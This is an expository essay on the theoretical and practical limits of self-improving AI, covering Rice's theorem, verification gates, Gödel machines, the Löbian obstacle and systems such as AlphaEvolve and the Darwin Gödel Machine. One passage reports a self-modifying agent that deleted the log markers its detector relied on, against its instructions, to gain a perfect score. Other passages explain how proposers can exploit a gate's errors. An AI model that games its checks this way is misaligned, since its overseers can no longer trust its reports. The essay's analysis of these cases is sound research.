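Burgin and Eberbach (2006) similarly claim that the best evolutionary algorithm does not exist and that an infinite sequence of better ones can only approach it. They introduce this claim with "as we know" and give no proof. Blum's theorem supports it only for certain functions, and only if "best" means fastest on all large inputs. The claim also conflicts with one of their theorems, which states that an unbounded search for the best evolutionary algorithm can succeed in the inductive mode. That mode requires the search to settle on an answer, so a best algorithm would have to exist.

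Whether a best algorithm exists depends on how algorithms are scored. If the score is the number of steps taken on a fixed set of test problems, there must be a best one, because step counts are whole numbers and cannot fall forever. A program that takes 1,000 steps can be followed by at most 1,000 successively faster ones. If the score can take any value below 1, improvement may continue forever through ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, but all the gains after the tenth value add up to less than a thousandth.

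## Certifying self-improvement

A system that rewrites itself needs a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change. The gate might be a set of tests, a proof checker or a second model that reviews the change. It has to reach a decision every time, or the process stops. But whether a change is an improvement depends on what the new program will do, perhaps on infinitely many inputs and with no time limit, and no program can determine this in general.

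### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to properties of its text, such as its length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

To prove this, suppose a program that never halts on any input lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.) Let g be a program that has the property. For any program p, we can write a program q that runs p on p's own text, ignores the result, and then runs g on q's input. If p halts on its own text, q computes the same function as g and so has the property. If p runs forever, q never halts and so lacks it. A program that decided the property would therefore decide the halting problem.

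For a fixed current version of a self-improving system, "scores higher than the current version" is a property of the candidate. If the score depends only on what the candidate computes, and some candidates score higher while others don't, Rice's theorem applies, so no gate that always halts can accept every improvement and reject every other candidate.

### A candidate that defeats its gate

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a single gate, their first theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. But their proof also constructs a candidate that a given gate misjudges.

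In this model, an agent is a program p that includes everything needed to run it, such as model weights and code. A proposal is another program q. The gate V takes p and q, always halts, and outputs 1 to accept the change or 0 to reject it. The true score J(p) is 1 if p halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. A gate can trivially be sound by rejecting every proposal, or complete by accepting every proposal.

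Suppose V is sound and complete, and let p be a program that outputs 0. Kleene's recursion theorem gives a program q that can use its own text. On input 0, q runs V on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects.

| Decision of V on q | Output of q | Score of q | V's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | 0 | 0 | accepts a change that is no improvement |
| reject | 1 | 1 | rejects an improvement |

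Since V always halts, so does q, and V is wrong about q either way. A programmer could add a special rule for q, but V with this rule is a new program, and the same construction yields a candidate that the new program misjudges. The argument works for any score that depends only on behaviour and can take at least two values, such as the expected reward in some environment.

Randomising the gate doesn't help, because a deterministic program can replace any randomised gate that always halts and errs with probability at most 1/3. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to construct q, but q still exists, and the proposer may learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a fixed program. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated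 loop, but it doesn't follow that a person would judge such candidates any better.

Moser and colleagues consider a searcher that only has to find one improvement among many proposals, which might seem easier than judging every proposal. The searcher receives the current program and the code of a program that generates an endless list of proposals. They prove that no searcher can always halt, return only improvements from the list, and return one whenever the list contains any. Their proof uses a list whose first entry scores 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if not, while all the other entries are copies of the current program.

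They present search as a weaker task that Rice's theorem does not cover. But any such searcher could serve as a gate. Given a list that starts with a candidate q and continues with copies of the current program, the searcher returns q if q is an improvement and reports failure if not. The second theorem therefore follows from the first.

The difficulty is in reporting that the list contains no improvement. If we know that the current program scores 0, a searcher that may run forever can run all the proposals in parallel until one outputs 1. It finds an improvement if the list contains one, and otherwise never stops.

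### What time limits restore

Practical systems limit how long each test may take. Let the bounded score J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A searcher that considers at most B proposals, and allows a limited number of steps for generating each one, can proceed as follows:

1. Run the current program for at most T steps to find its bounded score.
2. Generate the next proposal and run it for at most T steps. If its bounded score is higher, return it and halt.
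3. After B proposals, halt and report that none is better.

This searcher always halts and returns only improvements in the bounded score. If all B proposals appear in time and at least one improves that score, the searcher finds one that does. The limits may vary from case to case, provided the searcher can compute them beforehand. Moser and colleagues checked this theorem and the two negative ones with the proof assistant Lean.

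The self-defeating candidate no longer works because it has to run the searcher before it can answer. The searcher may spend T steps on each program it tests, so its total running time exceeds T. The candidate runs out of time and gets a bounded score of 0.

The result extends to agents that interact with an environment if a program can compute the environment's probabilities and rewards, and if the numbers of actions, observations and steps are finite. Exhaustive testing may still be impractical. With ten possible observations at each of twenty steps, there are up to 10²⁰ histories to evaluate.

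### Rising scores and falling performance

The guarantee covers only the bounded score, and a series of updates can raise that score while the system gets worse. Moser and colleagues prove this with a chain of programs, shown here for four tasks. "Fast" means the program solves the task within the time limit, and "slow" means it solves it just after the limit.

| Program | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Bounded score | True score |
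|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 4 |
| p₁ | fast | slow | slow | fails | 1 | 3 |
| p₂ | fast | fast | fails | fails | 2 | 2 |

Each of the two updates makes the program faster on one task but makes it fail another that it used to solve. The bounded score rises each time, so a gate that measures it perfectly accepts both updates, although the final program solves only half as many tasks as the first. None of these programs runs the gate or tries to deceive it.

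A slightly longer time limit would reveal the loss, because the measured scores would then be 4, 3 and 2. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend using a short limit for routine decisions and occasionally repeating the tests with a longer one. They do not establish how quickly performance could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these checks.

Whether the loss matters depends on the purpose, since p₂ is the best of the three for someone who needs every answer within the limit. A program that solves a task within the limit also solves it without the limit, so its true score can never be lower than its bounded score. The true score can be lower than the gate's score if the gate can credit wrong answers, as it can when it relies on a reviewing model's verdict.

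### The Gödel machine

A gate can also give up completeness and accept only changes that come with a proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving system on this principle. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function such as the expected total of future rewards. It then works like this:

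1. The searcher runs many short programs that write proofs and propose rewrites. They can extend a proof only with axioms and valid inferences, so no invalid step can get in.
2. It checks whether a proof ends in a target theorem, which states that carrying out the proposed rewrite now has higher utility than continuing with the present software.
3. If so, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

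The present software would keep looking for other rewrites, so the utility of keeping it already includes whatever it might find later. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for an alternative, and Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal in this sense. The proof doesn't require calculating either utility. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

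Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the guarantee requires them to be true. Consistent axioms can still be false. If set theory is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom that it is inconsistent. A false axiom about the environment could lead the machine to adopt a harmful rewrite even though its proof is valid.

Even with true axioms, the gate misses infinitely many improvements. Moser and colleagues show this for their score J. A program can list every improvement that the axioms prove by searching all proofs, but no program can list all true improvements. If one could, it could also take a candidate that outputs 1 on input 0 and list every program the candidate improves on, which would be all programs that do not output 1 on that input. Those programs are not computably enumerable, because they include ones that run forever. The gate must therefore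 miss infinitely many improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, a program could complete the list by adding them.

Suppose, for example, that the current program searches for a contradiction in set theory and outputs 1 if it finds one, while the candidate outputs 1 at once. If set theory is consistent, the candidate is an improvement. A gate that uses the axioms of set theory cannot prove this, because the proof would also show that set theory is consistent. With this score, the gate misses an improvement only when the current program runs forever and the gate cannot prove that it does. If the gate can prove that the current program scores 0, it can confirm any improvement by running the candidate until it outputs 1.

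Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and replies that in such cases "humans cannot do much either". However, people often adopt changes they have tested but cannot prove to be improvements.

### The Löbian obstacle

Proof-based systems face another difficulty if their successors also rely on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) named it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) derives it for an agent that has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, in some theory T, that the suggested action is at least as good as the default.

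Suppose the suggestion is to become a successor with the same design, which will accept proofs in a theory T′. The agent cannot examine those proofs yet, because the successor has not found them. It has to argue in general terms. The successor will depart from its own default only if T′ proves that the alternative is at least as good, and whatever T′ proves is true. For the second step, T has to prove

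□φ → φ

for each relevant statement φ, where □φ means that T′ proves φ.

Löb's theorem prevents the agent from simply keeping its theory (T′ = T), because T proves □φ → φ only if it already proves φ. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The extended theory proves that T does not prove φ, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

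The agent could therefore complete its argument only if T already proved that every action open to the successor was at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst possible policy. In ordinary cases, the agent cannot use this argument to justify even a successor identical to itself.

Adding □φ → φ to T as an axiom for every φ makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the procrastination paradox, in which an agent's goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Since the outcome is good either way, it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

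An agent can get around the obstacle by letting each successor use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can justify a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can't justify another in this way. Fallenstein found a better solution, an infinite sequence of true theories that an agent can move along forever. Each theory proves that the next is reliable for statements of the form "for every time t, …", where a program can check the claim for each t separately. "The system does not destroy the world by time t" could be such a claim.

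Other proposals use a different kind of reasoning. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* announced an approach by Paul Christiano that assigns probabilities to statements, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it leads to almost the same procrastination paradox. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a separate notion of what an agent may assert. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and introduces two logics that avoid this. According to *Vingean Reflection*, some formal models solve both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but researchers remain dissatisfied with them and have not fully explained why.

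Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also affects Gödel machines, and they add a second problem. The target theorem compares making a rewrite with continuing without it. A machine that continues keeps a verifier whose consistency it cannot prove. If that verifier is inconsistent, it could approve any action, including the best one, so the machine has difficulty proving that the rewrite is strictly better.

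Some rewrites avoid both problems because their benefit does not depend on any later proof. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial software begins with a long set-up phase that earns no reward, while pressing a lever repeatedly would earn the highest possible reward. Any delay reduces the total reward, so pressing the lever at once is better than continuing with the present software, whatever it might later prove. The obstacle is most serious for rewrites that leave a capable proof-based system in charge, which are the ones that matter most to continued self-improvement.

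### Worst cases and typical updates

These theorems all concern guarantees that hold in every case, so one can object that they have little bearing on ordinary updates. Schmidhuber argues that the infinite range of inputs in Rice's theorem is irrelevant to a real machine, which meets only a limited number of events in its lifetime. Programmers also routinely prove facts about particular programs, and a gate can require candidates to take a form that makes such proofs possible. Moser and colleagues agree that their negative theorems do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings.

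The objection is right about frequency. Every gate misjudges some candidates, but the proportion could be one in a trillion or nearly all of them. Hard cases do, however, arise without anyone designing them. A systematic survey of small machines turned up the Antihydra machine, which is an obstacle to finding S(6).

The candidates in a self-improving system are also not a random sample. If the proposer keeps whatever gets accepted, it favours changes that exploit the gate's mistakes, even without access to the gate's code. Moser and colleagues describe their self-defeating candidate as the formal counterpart of this behaviour. The resemblance is loose, because that candidate is built to reverse the gate's decision, while a real one may just do better on the tests than elsewhere. Their drift example is more relevant to practice, since it requires neither self-reference nor unlimited running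 time.

A similar dispute concerns the Löbian obstacle. Few people expect advanced AI to consist of a theorem prover. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Fallenstein and Soares worked, wrote in a response published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy that the systems in question need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. Limiting an agent's resources does not alone remove the obstacle either, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for such agents. But the obstacle may not apply to reasoning without proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers an estimator that revises its judgements in response to heuristic arguments, and finds it plausible that one could trust itself, although nobody yet has a clear picture of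 how it would work.

As Zhang and colleagues observe, projects that took up Schmidhuber's idea, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, judge their changes by tests and statistical estimates rather than proofs. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, studied agents that revise their own prompts, memory and tools while the underlying language model stays the same. A common rule accepts any change that raises the agent's score on a set of test cases. On three benchmarks for question answering and programming, an average of 45.59 per cent of the updates accepted under this rule made the agent worse. This happens because a small sample can favour the worse version by luck, and because an agent tested repeatedly on the same cases adapts to them.

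*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with statistical evidence. In a simplified version, the gate starts with a stake of 1 and bets on the candidate in a series of fresh tests. The stake grows by half when only the candidate succeeds, halves when only the current system succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. The gate accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 1/α. If the candidate is no better than the current system, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that the gate ever accepts it is at most α. With α at 2.5 per cent, the stake must reach 40, which takes ten wins in a row from the start.

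The risk of error would add up over many candidates, so the gate becomes stricter each time. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, it can allow the k-th candidate an error probability of

α_k = 0.05 / (k(k + 1)),

which is 2.5 per cent for the first candidate, 0.83 for the second and 0.42 for the third. These probabilities add up to 5 per cent over an infinite series. If the tests are valid, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the gate never accepts a change that is no improvement. A simple gate that compared the two versions on only eight test cases made such a mistake in 76.5 per cent of simulated runs on a numerical task.

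The gate is cautious, so it may reject a real improvement unless it runs many tests. Wu and colleagues calculate how many are enough for a version with a fixed number of tests. By their formula, about 370,000 tests give the tenth candidate a 90 per cent chance of acceptance if it is one percentage point better than the current system. For a gain of ten points, about 3,700 are enough. Gao and colleagues relax the requirement by limiting the expected share of harmful updates among those accepted, instead of the chance of accepting even one. Their gate reduced the average share of inferior updates to 2.78 per cent, and the agents improved more than they did with the stricter statistical gates in the comparison. Its guarantee assumes a known limit on how much repeated use of the same test cases inflates a candidate's score.

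Wu and colleagues do not let the system rewrite its gate, the test data or the record of how much risk remains. This avoids the Löbian obstacle by excluding the changes that cause it. A certificate issued under the old rules does not authorise new rules, so any change to the gate needs a separate justification from outside the system.

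## Evolutionary search in current self-improving AI systems

Current evolutionary systems for improving programs use a language model to mutate the code. Classical genetic programming alters code at random, and most random changes break the program. A language model instead receives the program and its score, then writes a change that has a fair chance of helping. According to *EvoMaestro* (2026), this method requires solutions that are runnable programs and a "computable, sufficiently reliable metric" to score them. Requiring a computable metric excludes the uncomputable fitness used in Chaitin's model.

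### AlphaEvolve

The best-known system of this kind is the one that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe in *AlphaEvolve*. The user supplies a working program, marks the blocks of code that may change and writes a function that scores any version. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt with their scores and instructions for proposing a change.
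3. Have a language model write the change as passages of code to find and replace.
4. Run the new program and score it.
5. Store it in the database with its score.

Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies many quick proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro adds occasional better ones. The database keeps a varied set of programs as well as the high-scoring ones. Easy tests eliminate weak candidates, while scoring a promising one may take about 100 hours of computing. The instructions in the prompt can also evolve, in a separate database. The scoring function, the database's rules, the models' weights and the rest of the code stay fixed.

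The most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49 multiplications of numbers, and for 56 years nobody found a shorter method of the same kind for real or complex numbers. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 for complex numbers. It evolved a program that searches for such methods, rather than evolving the method itself. It started from a standard optimisation algorithm and reached the successful version after 15 mutations. The reduction grows when the method is nested, treating blocks of a large matrix as single numbers. With ten levels of nesting, it multiplies matrices with 4¹⁰ rows, about a million, using (48/49)¹⁰, or about 81 per cent, of the multiplications that Strassen's method needs.

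| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for two 4 × 4 complex matrices | 49 | 48 |
| Multiplications for a 3 × 4 and a 4 × 7 matrix | 66 | 63 |
| Multiplications for two 3 × 3 matrices | 23 | 23 |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |

On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7 per cent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. A program it found made one component of Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which shortened the whole training by 1 per cent.

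To test what evolution contributes, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same initial program every time instead of programs from the database. With the same computing budget, results on the matrix and sphere problems were clearly worse. Using only a small language model also worsened results on the matrix problem. The older FunSearch system, also from Google DeepMind, needed millions of samples from its model, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands.

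### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve works on programs that a user supplies, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) improves a program that writes its own improvements. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with tests. The system starts from a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it instructions and tools. At first the agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

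In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It uses the parent's test logs to prompt for one new feature, and the parent then edits its own code to add that feature. The system runs the tests on the resulting child and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The language model and the rules for managing the archive and choosing parents stay fixed.

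Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 iterations, each producing one agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing all the changes. The best agent solved 50 per cent of SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real Python software, while the first solved 20 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The useful changes were ordinary engineering. For example, later agents could replace a few lines instead of a whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

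Two comparison runs did worse. When the first agent wrote every modification, early gains soon tapered off. When the system kept only its latest version, one bad change made the next improvement harder. The archive mattered because two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A search that kept only the best agent would have discarded both. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

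### Hyperagents and other successors

The DGM could not change one of its steps, the handwritten prompt that turns test logs into a proposal for a new feature. The prompt suited coding, where an agent that gets better at the tests probably also gets better at rewriting itself, but the same may not be true of an agent that gets better at reviewing papers. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the system rewrite this step as well. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can edit both parts.

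They tested it on predicting whether conferences accepted papers and on writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot to move. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made the modifications. The table gives median scores from five runs of 100 iterations each, on test tasks withheld from the agents during the run.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0 | 0.060 |
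| Original DGM | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent frozen | 0 | 0.213 |
| DGM with a prompt rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

One run used about 84 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), more than half of them for testing. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted DGM is not statistically significant, so they did about as well without hand-adaptation. On Polyglot, they did no better than the DGM.

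A transfer test provided evidence that the meta agents had learned something general. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took meta agents from these runs, froze them and had them improve a grader of mathematical olympiad solutions for 50 iterations. The median gain in accuracy was 0.62, whereas the original meta agent produced no gain. The transferred agents had acquired a memory of earlier attempts and code for tracking which changes had helped.

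Other successors change how the search chooses what to work on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. Its designers proved that, under certain assumptions, access to the true value of this rating is enough to simulate a Gödel machine. As in the results about oracles, the power comes from access to that value. The system itself has to estimate the rating, because the true value depends on descendants that the run has not yet produced. *LabBook* (2026) lists several systems that adapt their search strategy, including Dream-RSI, which replays completed searches to train a better exploration policy.

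The basic method has also become cheap and widely available. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that broke ten circle-packing records at a cost of $28. The script keeps only the best program found so far, not a database of programs. Google has sold general access to AlphaEvolve since July 2026, according to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

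### Higher scores without better work

Some of the reported gains overstate how much the systems improved at their tasks. In paper review, the initial agent scored 0 because it did not give its answers in the required format, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. One version that used the right format but accepted 99 per cent of papers was still right 49 per cent of the time, so much of the rise from 0 to 0.71 required no skill at reviewing.

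The same problem affects the transfer test, because the initial grader also scored 0 for its format. A fairer test started the system from a human-designed grader that already worked. After 200 iterations, accuracy on the full set of solutions had risen from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent, a real improvement but much smaller than 0.62. The transferred meta agents reliably fixed the interface, which the original one usually failed to do, so they had learned something useful about repairing agents.

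Selecting agents on a small set of tasks can inflate scores too. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the DGM's search, the score rose by 24 points, from 14 to 38 per cent. On the full benchmark it rose by 16.5 points, so about a third of the measured gain did not carry over. The remaining gain is still large. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also improved on Polyglot, scoring 28.9 per cent, although Polyglot played no part in that search.

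The clearest case of gaming comes from a separate experiment in which Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the DGM to reduce the language model's false reports of tool use. Their detector relied on markers in the agent's logs. One agent had no control over the detector itself but removed the markers, against its instructions, and got a perfect score because the detector had nothing left to find.

*RadonBench* (2026) guards against this in a search for sets of points with certain geometric properties. Only four functions may evolve, and after each program finishes, a fixed evaluator recomputes the score of every set from its coordinates. This works well when the answer is an object that a program can check, but it is harder when the aim is vague. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it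 to valid solutions.

### The five possible sources of extra power

None of the five sources takes these systems beyond Turing computability. Each system starts from a finite text made up of the initial program, the controlling code and the language model's weights. The weights have limited precision, and the model calculates next-word probabilities from them in finitely many arithmetical steps. The sequence of agents is therefore computable from the starting text, the random choices and any outside input. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly treats the DGM's agent code and archive as changeable state, and its model calls and test results as outside resources.

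The systems also return their answers after a finite time. A DGM run stops after 80 iterations and returns the best agent found, so it operates in Burgin and Eberbach's bounded mode. Even an endless run could raise its best score at most 200 times, because it is scored on 200 pass-or-fail tasks. Adding levels of improvement does not change this. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* discusses Metaⁿ, a system that repeatedly applies one fixed operation to its own layers, and points out that calling the layers "meta-levels" does not make them nested limits.

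Chance enters when a model samples its words and when the system draws a parent. In *Hyperagents*, the probability of choosing an agent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores and n is the number of its working children. Suppose m is 0.45. An agent that scores 0.40 and has no children is then three times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.50 and has four. An agent that scores only 0.10 and has no children still has about a quarter of the latter's chance.

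Zhang, Hu and colleagues use a similar rule and argue that, because every agent keeps some chance of selection, any path to improvement stays open with enough computing. The formula supports this argument for the choice of parents. The archive grows by about one agent per iteration, so until a given agent has another child, its chance of selection at iteration t falls no faster than in proportion to 1/t. Since 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, an endless run would almost surely choose every agent infinitely many times. But a path also requires the language model to write the right change. In *Hyperagents*, the model that writes the changes runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most likely next word. There may be useful changes that it would never write, so Eberbach's completeness condition is not guaranteed.

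Randomness still affects whether a particular run succeeds. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found its best-known mathematical result, a large "cap set" (a set of points with no three in a line). At that rate, there is about a 6 per cent chance that 100 further runs would all fail. This randomness affects how long a search takes, but fair coin tosses do not enlarge the class of problems it can solve.

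Outside data contribute much more. The language model's weights carry information from a very large amount of human text and code, which is probably the main reason so few mutations are needed. AlphaEvolve also receives running times measured on real chips, and because its components run in parallel, the order in which results reach the database depends on the hardware. No program inside the system generates these inputs. But each run receives only finitely many of them, and nothing suggests that they encode answers to an undecidable problem.

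That leaves self-modification. The three systems differ in how much of themselves they can change:

| Part | AlphaEvolve | DGM | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that does the task | marked blocks | yes | yes |
| Procedure that proposes changes | prompts only | partly | yes |
| Choice of parents | no | no | in one side experiment |
| Tasks and scoring | no | no | no |
| Weights of the language model | no | no | no |

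*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls hyperagents "fully open-ended", which is an overstatement because the last two rows of the table remain fixed. In the side experiment, the system began by choosing parents at random and could rewrite that rule. In every run, it soon arrived at a standard formula for balancing strong candidates against neglected ones. Its average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the handmade rule, but none of the differences was statistically significant. If a future system could rewrite every row of the table, the reduction to one fixed program would still apply.

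### Where progress levelled off

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that hyperagents stop improving within a few hundred iterations, and they do not claim to have shown unbounded or accelerating improvement. They suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may cause the plateau. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not run a version whose tasks grew harder as the agents improved.

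For the DGM, Zhang, Hu and colleagues name computing cost and the ability of the language model as the main limits, and leave open whether a longer run would have gone further. One of their tests supports the view that the language model was a limit. They ran the agent that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without changing its code, and it solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks. With the same newer model, the initial agent solved only 19 per cent, so the evolved code mattered as well. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* also notes a negative result for SICA, another agent that edits its own code, under the name "agent framework saturation". The name suggests that rewriting the code around a fixed model eventually brings little improvement.

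AlphaEvolve can escape this limit in principle, because it speeds up the training of the models that later versions will use. So far, Novikov and colleagues report that the gains are moderate and each round of feedback takes months. They consider the main limitation to be the need for an automated evaluator, which excludes much of natural science, where only some experiments can be simulated or automated.

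These are limits of evaluation, computing and model ability, and undecidability explains none of them. People had checked that every task in the version of SWE-bench used for the DGM was solvable, so a program that passes all the tests exists. Each test has a time limit, within which an agent can read only a limited amount of its own code. Only finitely many agents can therefore differ in how they behave on the tests, and an exhaustive search would eventually find one with a perfect score. The search would take impossibly long, and it might return a program that merely stores the answers.

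The same distinction applies to AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends the system for NP-complete problems, which exhaustive search can always solve but for which nobody knows a fast general method. For multiplying 3 × 3 matrices, AlphaEvolve did not improve on the 23 multiplications known since 1976, and nobody knows whether 22 would be enough. Over the complex numbers, 22 would be enough if and only if a certain system of 729 polynomial equations in 594 unknowns has a solution. Known algorithms can decide whether any such system has a solution, but they would take far too long on one this large.

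## What the answer implies for the power and predictability of AI

Nobody yet knows whether 22 multiplications are enough to multiply two 3 × 3 matrices, although the question is decidable. Many obstacles for AI are similar. A program that would overcome them exists, but it would take far too long to run or is hard to find. These obstacles are well within the limits of Turing computability, so we learn little about how capable AI systems can become from knowing that they stay within those limits.

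### Why Turing-computable systems can surpass people

A problem can be undecidable only if it has infinitely many cases. For any finite set of questions, some program contains a table of the right answers. If each question and each answer on an exam can fill at most ten pages, there are finitely many possible questions, so some program gives the best possible answer to every one. The table would be far too large to store, and the argument doesn't show how to find the answers. But it does show that being Turing-computable does not by itself limit the score AI can get on such an exam.

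People also face finitely many questions in their lives, so the limits of computability don't prevent AI from surpassing them. Even if the human mind could outdo every program over an endless series of problems, as Gödel thought possible, a program could still do better on all the problems people will ever have time to attempt.

An AI system that proves a theorem in a fixed formal system has not exceeded Turing computability, even though undecidability theorems apply directly to mathematics. A proof in such a system is a finite text, and a program can check whether each step follows from earlier ones. Another program can go through all texts in order of length and print the conclusion of every valid proof, so it eventually prints every theorem of the system, including any that the AI system proves.

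One of the theorems that AI proved in 2026 settled the invariant subspace problem. An invariant subspace is one that a linear transformation maps into itself. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear transformation has an invariant line through the origin (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, 2026). The problem concerns the standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which still has lengths and angles. For decades, nobody knew whether every linear transformation of this space that stretches lengths by at most some fixed factor has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space.

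In December 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, found by an internal Claude model, with a formal proof in Lean. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how the website's auditors rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate checkers. The proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

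The listing program would also have reached this proof, but not in any useful time. An alphabet of 100 characters gives 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 characters, and the Lean files are longer than that, at 3,753 lines. The model found a proof in a useful time, but computability theory doesn't cover how long a computation takes.

A super-Turing system might settle some famous problems without a proof. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some obvious ones, lie on a single line. A program can search for a zero elsewhere and halt if it finds one. A device that solved the halting problem could settle the hypothesis by determining whether that program halts. AI helped find a proof without such a device. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof in November 2026, after he and Claude had found it in about six weeks, according to Novaknown's *Machines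 Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

Super-Turing power might also be of little practical use, even if someone supplied the right sequence of evolutionary automata for an undecidable language. If each level automaton handles one word, in order of length, a 100-bit word has to pass through more than 2¹⁰⁰ automata, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion generations per second. A single automaton could handle all the 100-bit words, but for most languages it would need more than 10²⁷ states.

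### Time, energy and data

Eberbach sorts problems into four classes by the number of steps they need: polynomial, exponential, infinite but with a finite shortcut, and infinite with no shortcut. The practical limits on AI mostly lie around the boundary between the first two classes, both of which are within Turing computability.

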